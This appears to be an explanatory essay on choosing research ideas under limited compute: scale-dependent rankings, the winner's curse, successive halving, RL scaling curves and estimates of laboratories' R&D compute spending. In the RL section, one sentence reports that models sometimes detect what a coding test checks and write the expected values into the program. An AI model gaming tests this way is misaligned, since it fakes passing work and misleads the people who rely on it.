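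Some rankings do reverse as models get larger. When good text is scarce, a laboratory has to decide how many times to repeat it. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 repetitions of Wikipedia-derived text than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower, a large margin. Perhaps the larger model memorizes repeated text sooner. Measuring the small model more precisely wouldn't have revealed the reversal, because the better repetition count changed with model size.

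Rankings also change with model size in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pre-training, though the effect is milder. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven data recipes on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and again on one with 7 billion. The top two swapped places with almost equal scores, and the third fell to fifth.

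### The winner's curse

A simple statistical model shows what an accuracy of 80% means for a laboratory choosing one idea from many. Give every idea two scores: its result in the small test and its result at full scale. Measure both in standard deviations from the average idea, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The small test then picks the better of two random ideas with probability

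$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Setting this to 0.8 gives ρ = sin(0.3π), or about 0.81.

Now the laboratory tests 25 ideas and takes the one with the best small-scale score. The highest of 25 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. An idea with small-scale score x scores ρx on average at full scale, so the winner's average score there is 0.81 × 1.97, or about 1.59 standard deviations above the mean.

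This shortfall is the winner's curse, and it happens even when nobody cheats or makes a mistake. A top score usually reflects both a good idea and good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the large run. If full-scale results have a standard deviation of 2 points on some benchmark, a team that takes the small test at face value expects its winner to beat the average idea by 3.9 points, but the actual margin is 3.2 points.

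A team that knows ρ can correct for this by multiplying every score by ρ. If all the tests are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change which idea comes first, but the lower score may show that the winner isn't worth the engineering effort. If some tests are noisier than others, the correction can change the order. An idea that scores 1.8 in a test with a correlation of 0.5 has an expected value of 0.9, while one that scores 1.2 in a test with a correlation of 0.9 has an expected value of 1.08.

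The figures assume that the recipes are independent draws from a normal distribution. Those in *DataDecide* aren't, since many are variants of the same few collections. Near-identical recipes are hard to rank, but choosing the worse one makes almost no difference.

### Breadth against reliability

With a fixed budget, a laboratory can test many ideas badly or a few ideas well. The next table divides 100 units of compute in three ways. The correlations are assumptions made for illustration, not measurements:

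| Ideas tested | Compute per idea | Assumed correlation | Winner's apparent score | Winner's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.10 |

The middle option is best here. The team that tests 100 ideas gets the winner with the highest test score, but that winner also falls furthest short of its score. The team that tests five can trust its result but has few ideas to choose from. If the cheapest test had a correlation of 0.7, testing all 100 ideas would be best, with an expected value of 1.76. Better benchmarks therefore reduce mistakes and also make it worthwhile to try more ideas.

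Assuming that the value of ideas is normally distributed may understate the benefit of testing many ideas. If a few rare ideas are worth far more than all the others, as the Transformer was, a laboratory that tests only five ideas will probably miss them, and even a poor test may reveal a very large gain.

### Successive halving

A laboratory can also test ideas in two stages, using more compute per idea in the second. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, tests 50 ideas for 1 unit each, and retests the best 12 for 4 units each. With the same assumed correlations, the final winner has an expected value of about 1.75, higher than in any row of the table. The first test only has to keep good ideas among the top 12, and it can do that without ranking them accurately.

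Successive halving, a standard algorithm for tuning hyperparameters, extends this to many rounds. With 64 ideas, it works as follows:

1. Train all 64 with 1 unit of compute each.
2. Rank them, drop the worse half, and give each of the remaining 32 a run of 2 units.
3. Keep halving the number of ideas and doubling the compute, which leaves 16 ideas with 4 units, 8 with 8, 4 with 16, and 2 with 32.
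4. Take the better of the last two.

Each of the six rounds uses 64 units, for a total of 384. Giving all 64 ideas the longest run would take 2,048 units. If each round continues the earlier runs instead of starting larger models from scratch, the total falls to 224. An experiment ladder is a looser version of this procedure, in which people decide how many ideas to promote.

Noise does more harm when a laboratory stops runs early, because a dropped idea has no chance to recover. Heineman and colleagues found that, at almost every point in training, a running average of recent scores predicted the final ranking of partly trained models better than the latest score did. A laboratory could use this average in every round to decide which runs to stop.

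Averaging is no help when the curves really cross. Suppose that idea A's loss above the irreducible level is 0.50 × C^(−0.10) and idea B's is 0.55 × C^(−0.15), with C in units of compute:

| Compute | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.447 |
| 32 | 0.354 | 0.327 |

B overtakes A at about 7 units and is clearly better at 32. But if most of the other ideas resemble A, B drops out in the first round. Running more seeds in that round would only make the laboratory more confident in the wrong choice. Optimizer comparisons have this problem when the learning rate falls late in training, and such reversals also occur in reinforcement learning.

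A laboratory can start with larger runs, drop fewer ideas per round, or reserve some places for ideas that start poorly but improve quickly. Each option uses compute that could have gone to testing more ideas. The third also requires estimating how quickly each idea improves, and fitted curves did no better than simple ranking in *DataDecide*.

### What research taste adds

The calculations so far treat all ideas as equally promising before testing, but researchers consider some more promising than others. Research taste is their skill at telling which ones are promising. In this model, better taste means a better prior, which is a more accurate estimate of an idea's value before any run.

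Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas and can test only 25 of them, using tests that have a correlation of 0.8 with the ideas' true values. If it picks the 25 at random, the winner's expected value is 1.57, as before. If a researcher picks them instead, using guesses that have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true values, the winner's expected value rises to about 1.9, even though such guesses identify the better of two ideas only about 60% of the time. That is close to the 1.97 the laboratory would get from perfectly reliable tests of 25 random ideas.

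The same judgment adds little after a good test. Adding a guess with a correlation of 0.3 to an independent test with a correlation of 0.8 raises the correlation only to 0.81. Judgment therefore matters most for shortening the long lists of ideas that Douglas described, and in fields where even the best practical test is poor. It can also do harm, because a researcher whose guesses favor familiar ideas will leave out good unfamiliar ones.

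### Measuring and learning taste

The most direct evidence that taste can be learned comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether language models could predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After they fine-tuned it on 6,000 older pairs and added a program that looked up related papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

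Human experts found the task very hard. The majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 of 45 pairs from language research (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Selecting the best expert for each topic after the fact gave 60%, but the winner's curse inflates that figure.

The published pairs may also be easier for a machine to judge than real choices. Papers usually report that the new method beat the old ones, so a system could score well by recognizing which method the paper was promoting. Wen, Si and colleagues tested for simple versions of this, such as a preference for newer or longer ideas, and found little effect. On 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, accuracy was 63.6%, which is lower than 77% but, by the calculation above, still high enough to be valuable for choosing what to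 test.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a different part of taste, the ability to plan a series of experiments on a given problem. On eight tasks, a person or an AI model proposed experiments, and the same coding program carried them out on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time counts as having twice the expert's taste. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The expert score on each task was the best of at least two people's attempts, which made the comparison demanding.

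Planning experiments involves predicting their results, since nobody needs to run an experiment whose outcome is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. Repeating the last score gave an average scaled error of 0.61, and random variation made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models closed about half of the gap between those two errors.

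People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, which makes it prone to choosing results that scored well partly by luck (the winner's curse). This mattered less in these tasks than it would in a laboratory, because scoring was fast and had little noise. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried had their results fall by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

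Choosing among one's own ideas seems harder. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose small follow-up experiments in groups of five and rank each group. Separate AI programs then ran all the proposals. The models' first choices matched the AI judges' top choice more often than random picks did, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first experiment the model wrote down.

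Other researchers measure taste by which ideas the scientific community goes on to cite or pursue. According to *TIGER* (2026), Tong and colleagues trained a judge on citation data and used it to reward a model that generates ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work that human researchers pursued and found that the models fell well short. The models were better at identifying a field's current directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. These measures favor agreement with other researchers, who may be following a fashion, and a widely cited idea can still fail in a large training run.

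## Reinforcement learning recipes whose rankings change with compute

Successive halving can discard the best idea when learning curves cross. Crossings are a particular problem in reinforcement learning, the training that follows pre-training, because some recipes improve quickly but level off at a lower score than slower ones. Since 2025, several groups have tried to use the early part of a run to predict the score at which it will level off.

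### Training on graded answers

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes answers to problems, a program grades them, and the optimizer makes the better answers more likely. Developers mostly use problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or coding tasks with tests.

In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Answer i, with reward r_i, then gets an "advantage" of

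$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The set of useful problems therefore changes as the model improves.

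Sparse rewards make RL experiments slow and noisy. In the 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Trenton Bricken told Patel that pre-training gives a model some signal at every token, while RL often gives it a signal only at the end of an attempt. A 14,000-token answer may yield a single "right" or "wrong". The reward can also be misleading. Sholto Douglas, by then at Anthropic, said in the same interview that models sometimes work out what a coding test checks and write the expected values directly into the program.

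Researchers also have yet to find a guiding principle for predictable scaling in RL, according to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). In the paper's own experiments, which used two game environments instead of language models, results did extrapolate well across a hundredfold increase in compute. But Elo scores, which rate players by their results against one another, were much more predictable than the average score per game.

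### A ceiling and a speed

The largest systematic attempt to find such a law for language models is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

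$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the recipe would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B and C_mid together describe a recipe's speed.

A typical experiment used 80 chips, 64 only to generate answers and 16 to update the model. The researchers first tested changes to a baseline recipe in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, stopping there because some versions became unstable in longer runs. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed the choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

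One change that raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, was computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision. The chips that generate answers and the chips that train the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training software corrects for this difference by weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, but rounding errors at lower precision distort that ratio.

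The loss function also affected the performance ceiling. In DAPO, a variant of GRPO, a token can stop contributing to the update once its ratio passes a limit, and changing that limit changed the ceiling. CISPO, which caps the token's weight but keeps the token in the update, had a much higher ceiling than DAPO and was far less sensitive to its settings. GSPO did almost as well as CISPO, but some of its runs collapsed midway.

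Other choices mainly affected speed. In the older schedule, one group of chips generates a batch of answers and another then trains the model on it, which leaves chips idle. PipelineRL sends each new version of the model to the generating chips immediately, even when they are partway through an answer. It reached a similar ceiling with considerably less compute. How the advantages were normalized made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

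The division between ceiling and speed is not entirely clean. When Khatri and colleagues removed components one at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within their error margin of 0.02, and the main effect was a loss of speed. Even the 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one. As with the Transformer's components, the value of a change depended on the rest of the design.

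Changes to the scale of the finished recipe did move its ceiling:

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: answers up to 14,000 tokens, 768 answers per update | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

### When early stopping picks the wrong recipe

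Longer answers raised the ceiling but took more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint. The formula shows what this would do to an early comparison. The next table uses the fitted values for the 14,000-token and 32,000-token versions and assumes that both start from a pass rate of 0.40:

| GPU-hours | 14,000-token answers | 32,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.481 | 0.409 |
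| 4,000 | 0.548 | 0.430 |
| 8,000 | 0.589 | 0.484 |
| 16,000 | 0.604 | 0.562 |
| 28,000 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.641 |

The recipe with short answers scores higher until about 28,000 GPU-hours, or two weeks on 80 chips, so anyone who picks the higher-scoring recipe before then will pick short answers. Their lead is almost 12 percentage points at 4,000 GPU-hours, where the first round of tests ended, and still four points at 16,000. The point where the two recipes score equally depends on the assumed starting pass rate, but it falls between roughly 20,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours for any rate between 0.2 and 0.5.

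Comparing rates of improvement helps identify the better recipe only at higher compute. Between 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the short-answer recipe is both ahead and improving faster. Between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, it gains less than two points while the long-answer recipe gains almost eight, so a careful team would keep the long-answer recipe.

The best length for answers depends on the compute budget, and a laboratory with only 16,000 GPU-hours should choose short ones. Khatri and colleagues recommend raising the performance ceiling first and improving speed second, which makes sense for a company that expects to train for much longer than it tests.

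Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found similar crossings when they varied the number of answers per problem. Their experiments took about 120,000 hours on H200 chips and used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With few answers per problem, the models improved quickly and then leveled off, while with many they improved for longer and did better at high compute. However, 2,048 answers per problem never did better than 512. Khatri and colleagues had found that this number hardly mattered, but they kept the total number of answers per update fixed. In the tests that produced the crossings, Cheng, Xie and colleagues instead fixed the number of problems, so more answers per problem also meant a larger batch.

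The rankings also changed with problem difficulty. Penalties that keep a model's answers varied and close to those of the original model gave the best results on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones. A team that tests a recipe on problems that are easy for its small model could therefore choose the wrong settings for harder problems.

### How early a ceiling can be estimated

Khatri and colleagues tested their curve on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run followed the prediction closely, and refitting the curve to the whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655. A power law fitted to the same early data did much worse, predicting that the model would eventually solve every problem.

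This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests, because the curve was already flattening where the prediction began. By the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 added only about another 5%. A similar test on Llama 4 Scout, in which the curve was fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000, also began with about 90% of the gain complete.

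Early in a run, the ceiling is much harder to find. When C is far below C_mid, the formula reduces to

$$R(C) - R_0 \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces almost the same early curve. Suppose an invented recipe has the same B as the long-answer version, a ceiling of 0.80 and a midpoint of 14,600 GPU-hours. At 4,000 GPU-hours, its pass rate differs from the long-answer version's by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random variation in the 16,000 test answers alone could have a standard error of up to 0.4 points. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the two recipes are 15 points apart.

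Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, likewise conclude that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling until a run levels off. For shorter runs they use a log-linear law, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This can't hold forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but it works as an approximation because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

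Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, for 200 updates each. Both laws fitted these results almost perfectly. When training continued to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the S-curve predicted. Extrapolations were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but less so for coding and planning.

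General forecasting methods have done poorly so far. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how training runs will continue, the best language model scored 0.43 on RL reward curves and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. Forecasters trained on public runs did worse than repeating the last reward, and none of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail.

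A laboratory may correctly forecast a recipe's score on a measure that doesn't reflect the performance it wants. Khatri and colleagues saw small-batch runs keep improving on held-out problems from their training collection after progress on separate benchmarks had stalled. Cheng, Huang and colleagues often found that RL made a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The ranking of two recipes could therefore depend on how many attempts the laboratory expects to allow.

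### Tests closer to frontier scale

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compares its own runs with those of AI laboratories. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 GPU-hours of RL on older H800 chips, which was 3.75% of its pre-training compute. The paper's longest ScaleRL run used as many GPU-hours, but on a far smaller model. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

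The published results closest to frontier scale come from two companies' own models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the scores of a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, kept rising log-linearly over thousands of RL updates. By the 6ND rule, the model's pre-training took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports log-linear gains, on both training and unseen problems, but calls large-scale RL "notoriously prone to instability". Meta plots the gains against the number of updates and gives no compute figures.

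These curves offer some reassurance that RL won't stall on large models. But, as with Moonshot's use of Muon, a smooth run doesn't show whether a rejected recipe would have done better. Khatri and colleagues compared the recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model.

A smaller test did show that small runs can guide the training of a larger model. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a rule for splitting an RL budget, derived from runs on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The rule was then tested on a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the compute of the largest earlier runs. Following it gave a success rate of about 51%, compared with 47% for a rule borrowed from Chinchilla and 43% for a naive split. The test covered only one held-out point with three seeds, so it doesn't show how far the rule extends.

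### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

The difficulty of predicting RL may have shaped one of OpenAI's main releases. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI inferred this from outside OpenAI and calls the exact numbers uncertain. The comparison covers only the runs that produced the released models. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included.

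Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New RL methods for reasoning then made post-training far more effective. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and reach the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would perform as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind.

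OpenAI built a better model with less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or trained a smaller model for much longer. Epoch AI thinks both would have taken too many experiments and too much time. A large model runs slowly on its training tasks, so every trial takes longer. OpenAI also needed high-quality training problems and faced competition, especially from Anthropic's strong coding models. Epoch AI therefore believes that OpenAI scaled RL on a smaller model as far as it could before the release.

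These reasons are inferences too, since OpenAI hasn't confirmed them. Epoch AI mentions the lower cost of serving a smaller model as another possible motive but is unsure how much it mattered. OpenAI could also have trained a large model and then distilled it (trained a smaller model to imitate it).

Douglas, at a rival laboratory, gave a similar reason for caution when Patel asked him why companies were still spending so little on RL compared with pre-training. He said a laboratory wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a very large run, and compared the decision to launching a space mission, where a ship that leaves later with better technology may arrive first. He added that RL is more forgiving than pre-training in that a team can add abilities to a model step by step, while a mistake halfway through pre-training can ruin the run.

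Epoch AI expected the shift towards smaller training runs to be temporary. It cited an estimate that RL compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then raise total training compute almost in proportion. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI was held back by a shortage of training data or suitable RL problems.

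In a controlled experiment, Shen and colleagues found some support for devoting a larger share of compute to RL. They pre-trained small models on chess games and then applied RL to chess puzzles. As the total compute budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. The best split can therefore change with the size of the budget, so a laboratory can't simply copy the one that worked for its last model. Results from chess models this small don't establish how OpenAI should divide its compute.

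## OpenAI's 2024 compute budget: what experiments cost and who gets the chips

The final training run accounts for only a small part of what a laboratory spends on developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute, which includes all the compute used to develop models, including final training runs. The final runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of the total.

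OpenAI hasn't published how much of its compute spending went to final training runs. Epoch AI estimated the share from press reports about OpenAI's finances and its own estimates for individual models, so the exact share is uncertain. But the errors would have to be very large for final runs to make up most of the spending.

### Where the $5 billion comes from

OpenAI gave investors financial documents in September 2024, and The Information and The New York Times reported on their contents. For 2024, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI's accountants had spread the research costs over "multiple years", so the company spent more than $1 billion on research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and counted $2 billion. It then added training and research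 together, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them.

The two-year assumption affects the result only modestly. If OpenAI had counted the whole research cost in one year, R&D compute would be $4 billion and the final runs' share would be 12%. If it had spread the cost over three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share would be 8%.

The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but later figures fit them reasonably well. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's total research and development expense for 2024 was $7.81 billion. That total includes salaries and other non-compute costs, and is large enough to also include $5 billion of compute.

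For the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, since companies train models some months before releasing them. GPT-4.5 matters most. Epoch AI had better evidence about its chips than about its FLOP, so it multiplied three ranges:

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
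| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The run cost $130 million if all three are at the low end of their ranges and $1.2 billion if all are at the high end. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, most of the $500 million.

Epoch AI estimated the other models' compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. Its estimate for GPT-4o is 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training that turned GPT-4o and its smaller version into the early reasoning models, such as o1, took another 1% to 30% of the base models' compute. For Sora Turbo, a video model, the high estimate is a hundred times the low one.

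Even if all these estimates are at their high end, the final runs cost about $1.7 billion, assuming chips cost $2 an hour and run at a quarter of their peak speed. That is about a third of the $5 billion, and the estimates are unlikely to all be so far off in the same direction.

### What the other 90% pays for

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu, also at Epoch AI, list what the rest includes: experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation (training text written by models), basic research, and training models that are never released. Derisking runs also belong in this group, because Epoch AI counts only the run that produced the released version as a final training run.

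The 90% estimate is an upper limit on the share of OpenAI's R&D compute that goes to testing ideas. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is an ingredient of the final model, much like text collected from the web. The training of any large model that disappointed and was never released is included too, even if the company meant it to be a final run. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far below 90% the real figure lies.

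The split is also in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs fail, and while researchers look for bugs. During a final run, engineers try hard to keep every chip busy. Suppose final runs take 10% of the money and run chips at 35% of their peak speed, while everything else runs them at 15%. Final runs would then account for about 21% of the FLOP, about twice their share of the dollars.

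### MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year might be unusual. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, provided a comparison when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimated how much of it went to final runs:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
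|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

They compared each company's spending with the models it released over a period starting and ending one quarter later. To price a run of C FLOP, they used

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{F \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

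F is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is the utilization (the fraction of that speed the run achieves), and p is the price per chip-hour. They assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00.

If the two ranges are treated as Denain and Wu treated them, they alone make the shares uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, so Z.ai's share could be from about 6% to 25% and MiniMax's from about 11% to 46%. MiniMax's share is even less certain because its video model Hailuo 02 cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu get 12.2% for MiniMax, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That understates the share somewhat, because they excluded Hailuo's final runs but couldn't exclude the research behind them.

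Z.ai's figure probably overstates the final runs' share of its total R&D compute. The company disclosed what it paid outside providers for compute but not what it spent on its own research hardware, so the total was probably higher.

The evidence indicates that final runs took less than half of the money at all three companies, but it isn't enough to rank the companies by that share. A ranking would help test the theory that companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs. In theory, they need fewer experiments because they can learn from published papers, rumors, and the outputs of better models. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

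The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, which many people overlooked with DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 put the training cost at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies above, the full compute bill would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million, though DeepSeek's actual share could be quite different.

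### Newer figures

OpenAI's spending has grown quickly since 2024. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites a 2026 Financial Times report based on audited accounts first obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron. TechSpot reports that $19.18 billion went to research and development, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft.

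It is unclear how much of that was R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI adds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference that year. These figures imply about $8 billion of R&D compute, which is less than the R&D payments to Microsoft alone. Some of those payments may have covered other things, or the $16 billion may leave out some compute. Either way, OpenAI's R&D compute bill seems to have grown by at least 60% in a year.

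R&D accounted for about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, or nearly three quarters. Its share then shrank, and by 2025 serving users took about half of the compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

The most detailed official figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October ahead of its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks them down:

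| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are the magazine's estimates. By these numbers, Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in six months of 2026 than OpenAI did in all of 2024. Anthropic's R&D share rose from about 52% to 66%, while OpenAI's had fallen the year before. But Anthropic's figure includes its staff's use of Claude, which may have grown a lot, and the breakdown doesn't separate final runs from experiments. There is therefore still no figure from another company of similar size to compare with Epoch AI's 10% for OpenAI.

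### What a fixed budget buys

With the formula that Denain and Wu used, one can work out what a research team gets for its money. Take $10 million, chips at $2 an hour with the H100's peak speed, and a utilization of 25%. Each dollar then buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If every model reads 20 tokens per parameter, the budget pays for the following:

| Model size | Cost of one run | Runs for $10 million |
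|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | $270 | 37,000 |
| 10 billion | $27,000 | 370 |
| 100 billion | $2.7 million | 3 |

Real teams would get fewer runs, because many train on more text than this and experiments often waste chip time. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by around 30% that year, which would cut each number in the last column by almost a quarter.

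Suppose a laboratory plans a $400 million final run, about what GPT-4.5's cost if we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, and considers a derisking run at a tenth of that cost. The $40 million would pay for nearly 1,500 training runs of 10-billion-parameter models. If testing an idea properly takes ten such runs, to compare the old and new designs with several settings and seeds, the derisking run would use money that could test about 150 ideas.

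Whether the derisking run is worth it depends on how often ideas work and how likely the final run is to fail. Suppose one idea in 50 cuts the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 1.1, and these gains multiply. The 150 tests would yield three such ideas, with a combined gain of 1.33, and the laboratory could reach the same performance for about $300 million instead of $400 million. To save as much, the derisking run would have to lower the chance of losing the whole final run by 25 percentage points.

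If only one idea in 150 works, the tests save $36 million, and the derisking run breaks even when it lowers the risk by 9 percentage points. The case for the derisking run would be stronger if gains shrank at scale or overlapped with one another. It is also stronger because a laboratory that loses a final run loses months to its competitors. However, a good idea can help every later model, which favors the tests.

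The choice is harder than the dollar figures suggest, because laboratories can't get more chips quickly. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that short-term compute usually costs more per unit. At any moment, a laboratory has a nearly fixed number of chips, and a $40 million run would use 20,000 of them for about six weeks.

GPT-4.5 probably had a much larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If growth was steady, OpenAI had roughly 200,000 in mid-2024, when Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was training on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. A run that took less than a tenth of the year's R&D budget may therefore have occupied between a fifth and a half of the company's chips for several months, leaving other projects to share the rest.

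### More research or a larger run

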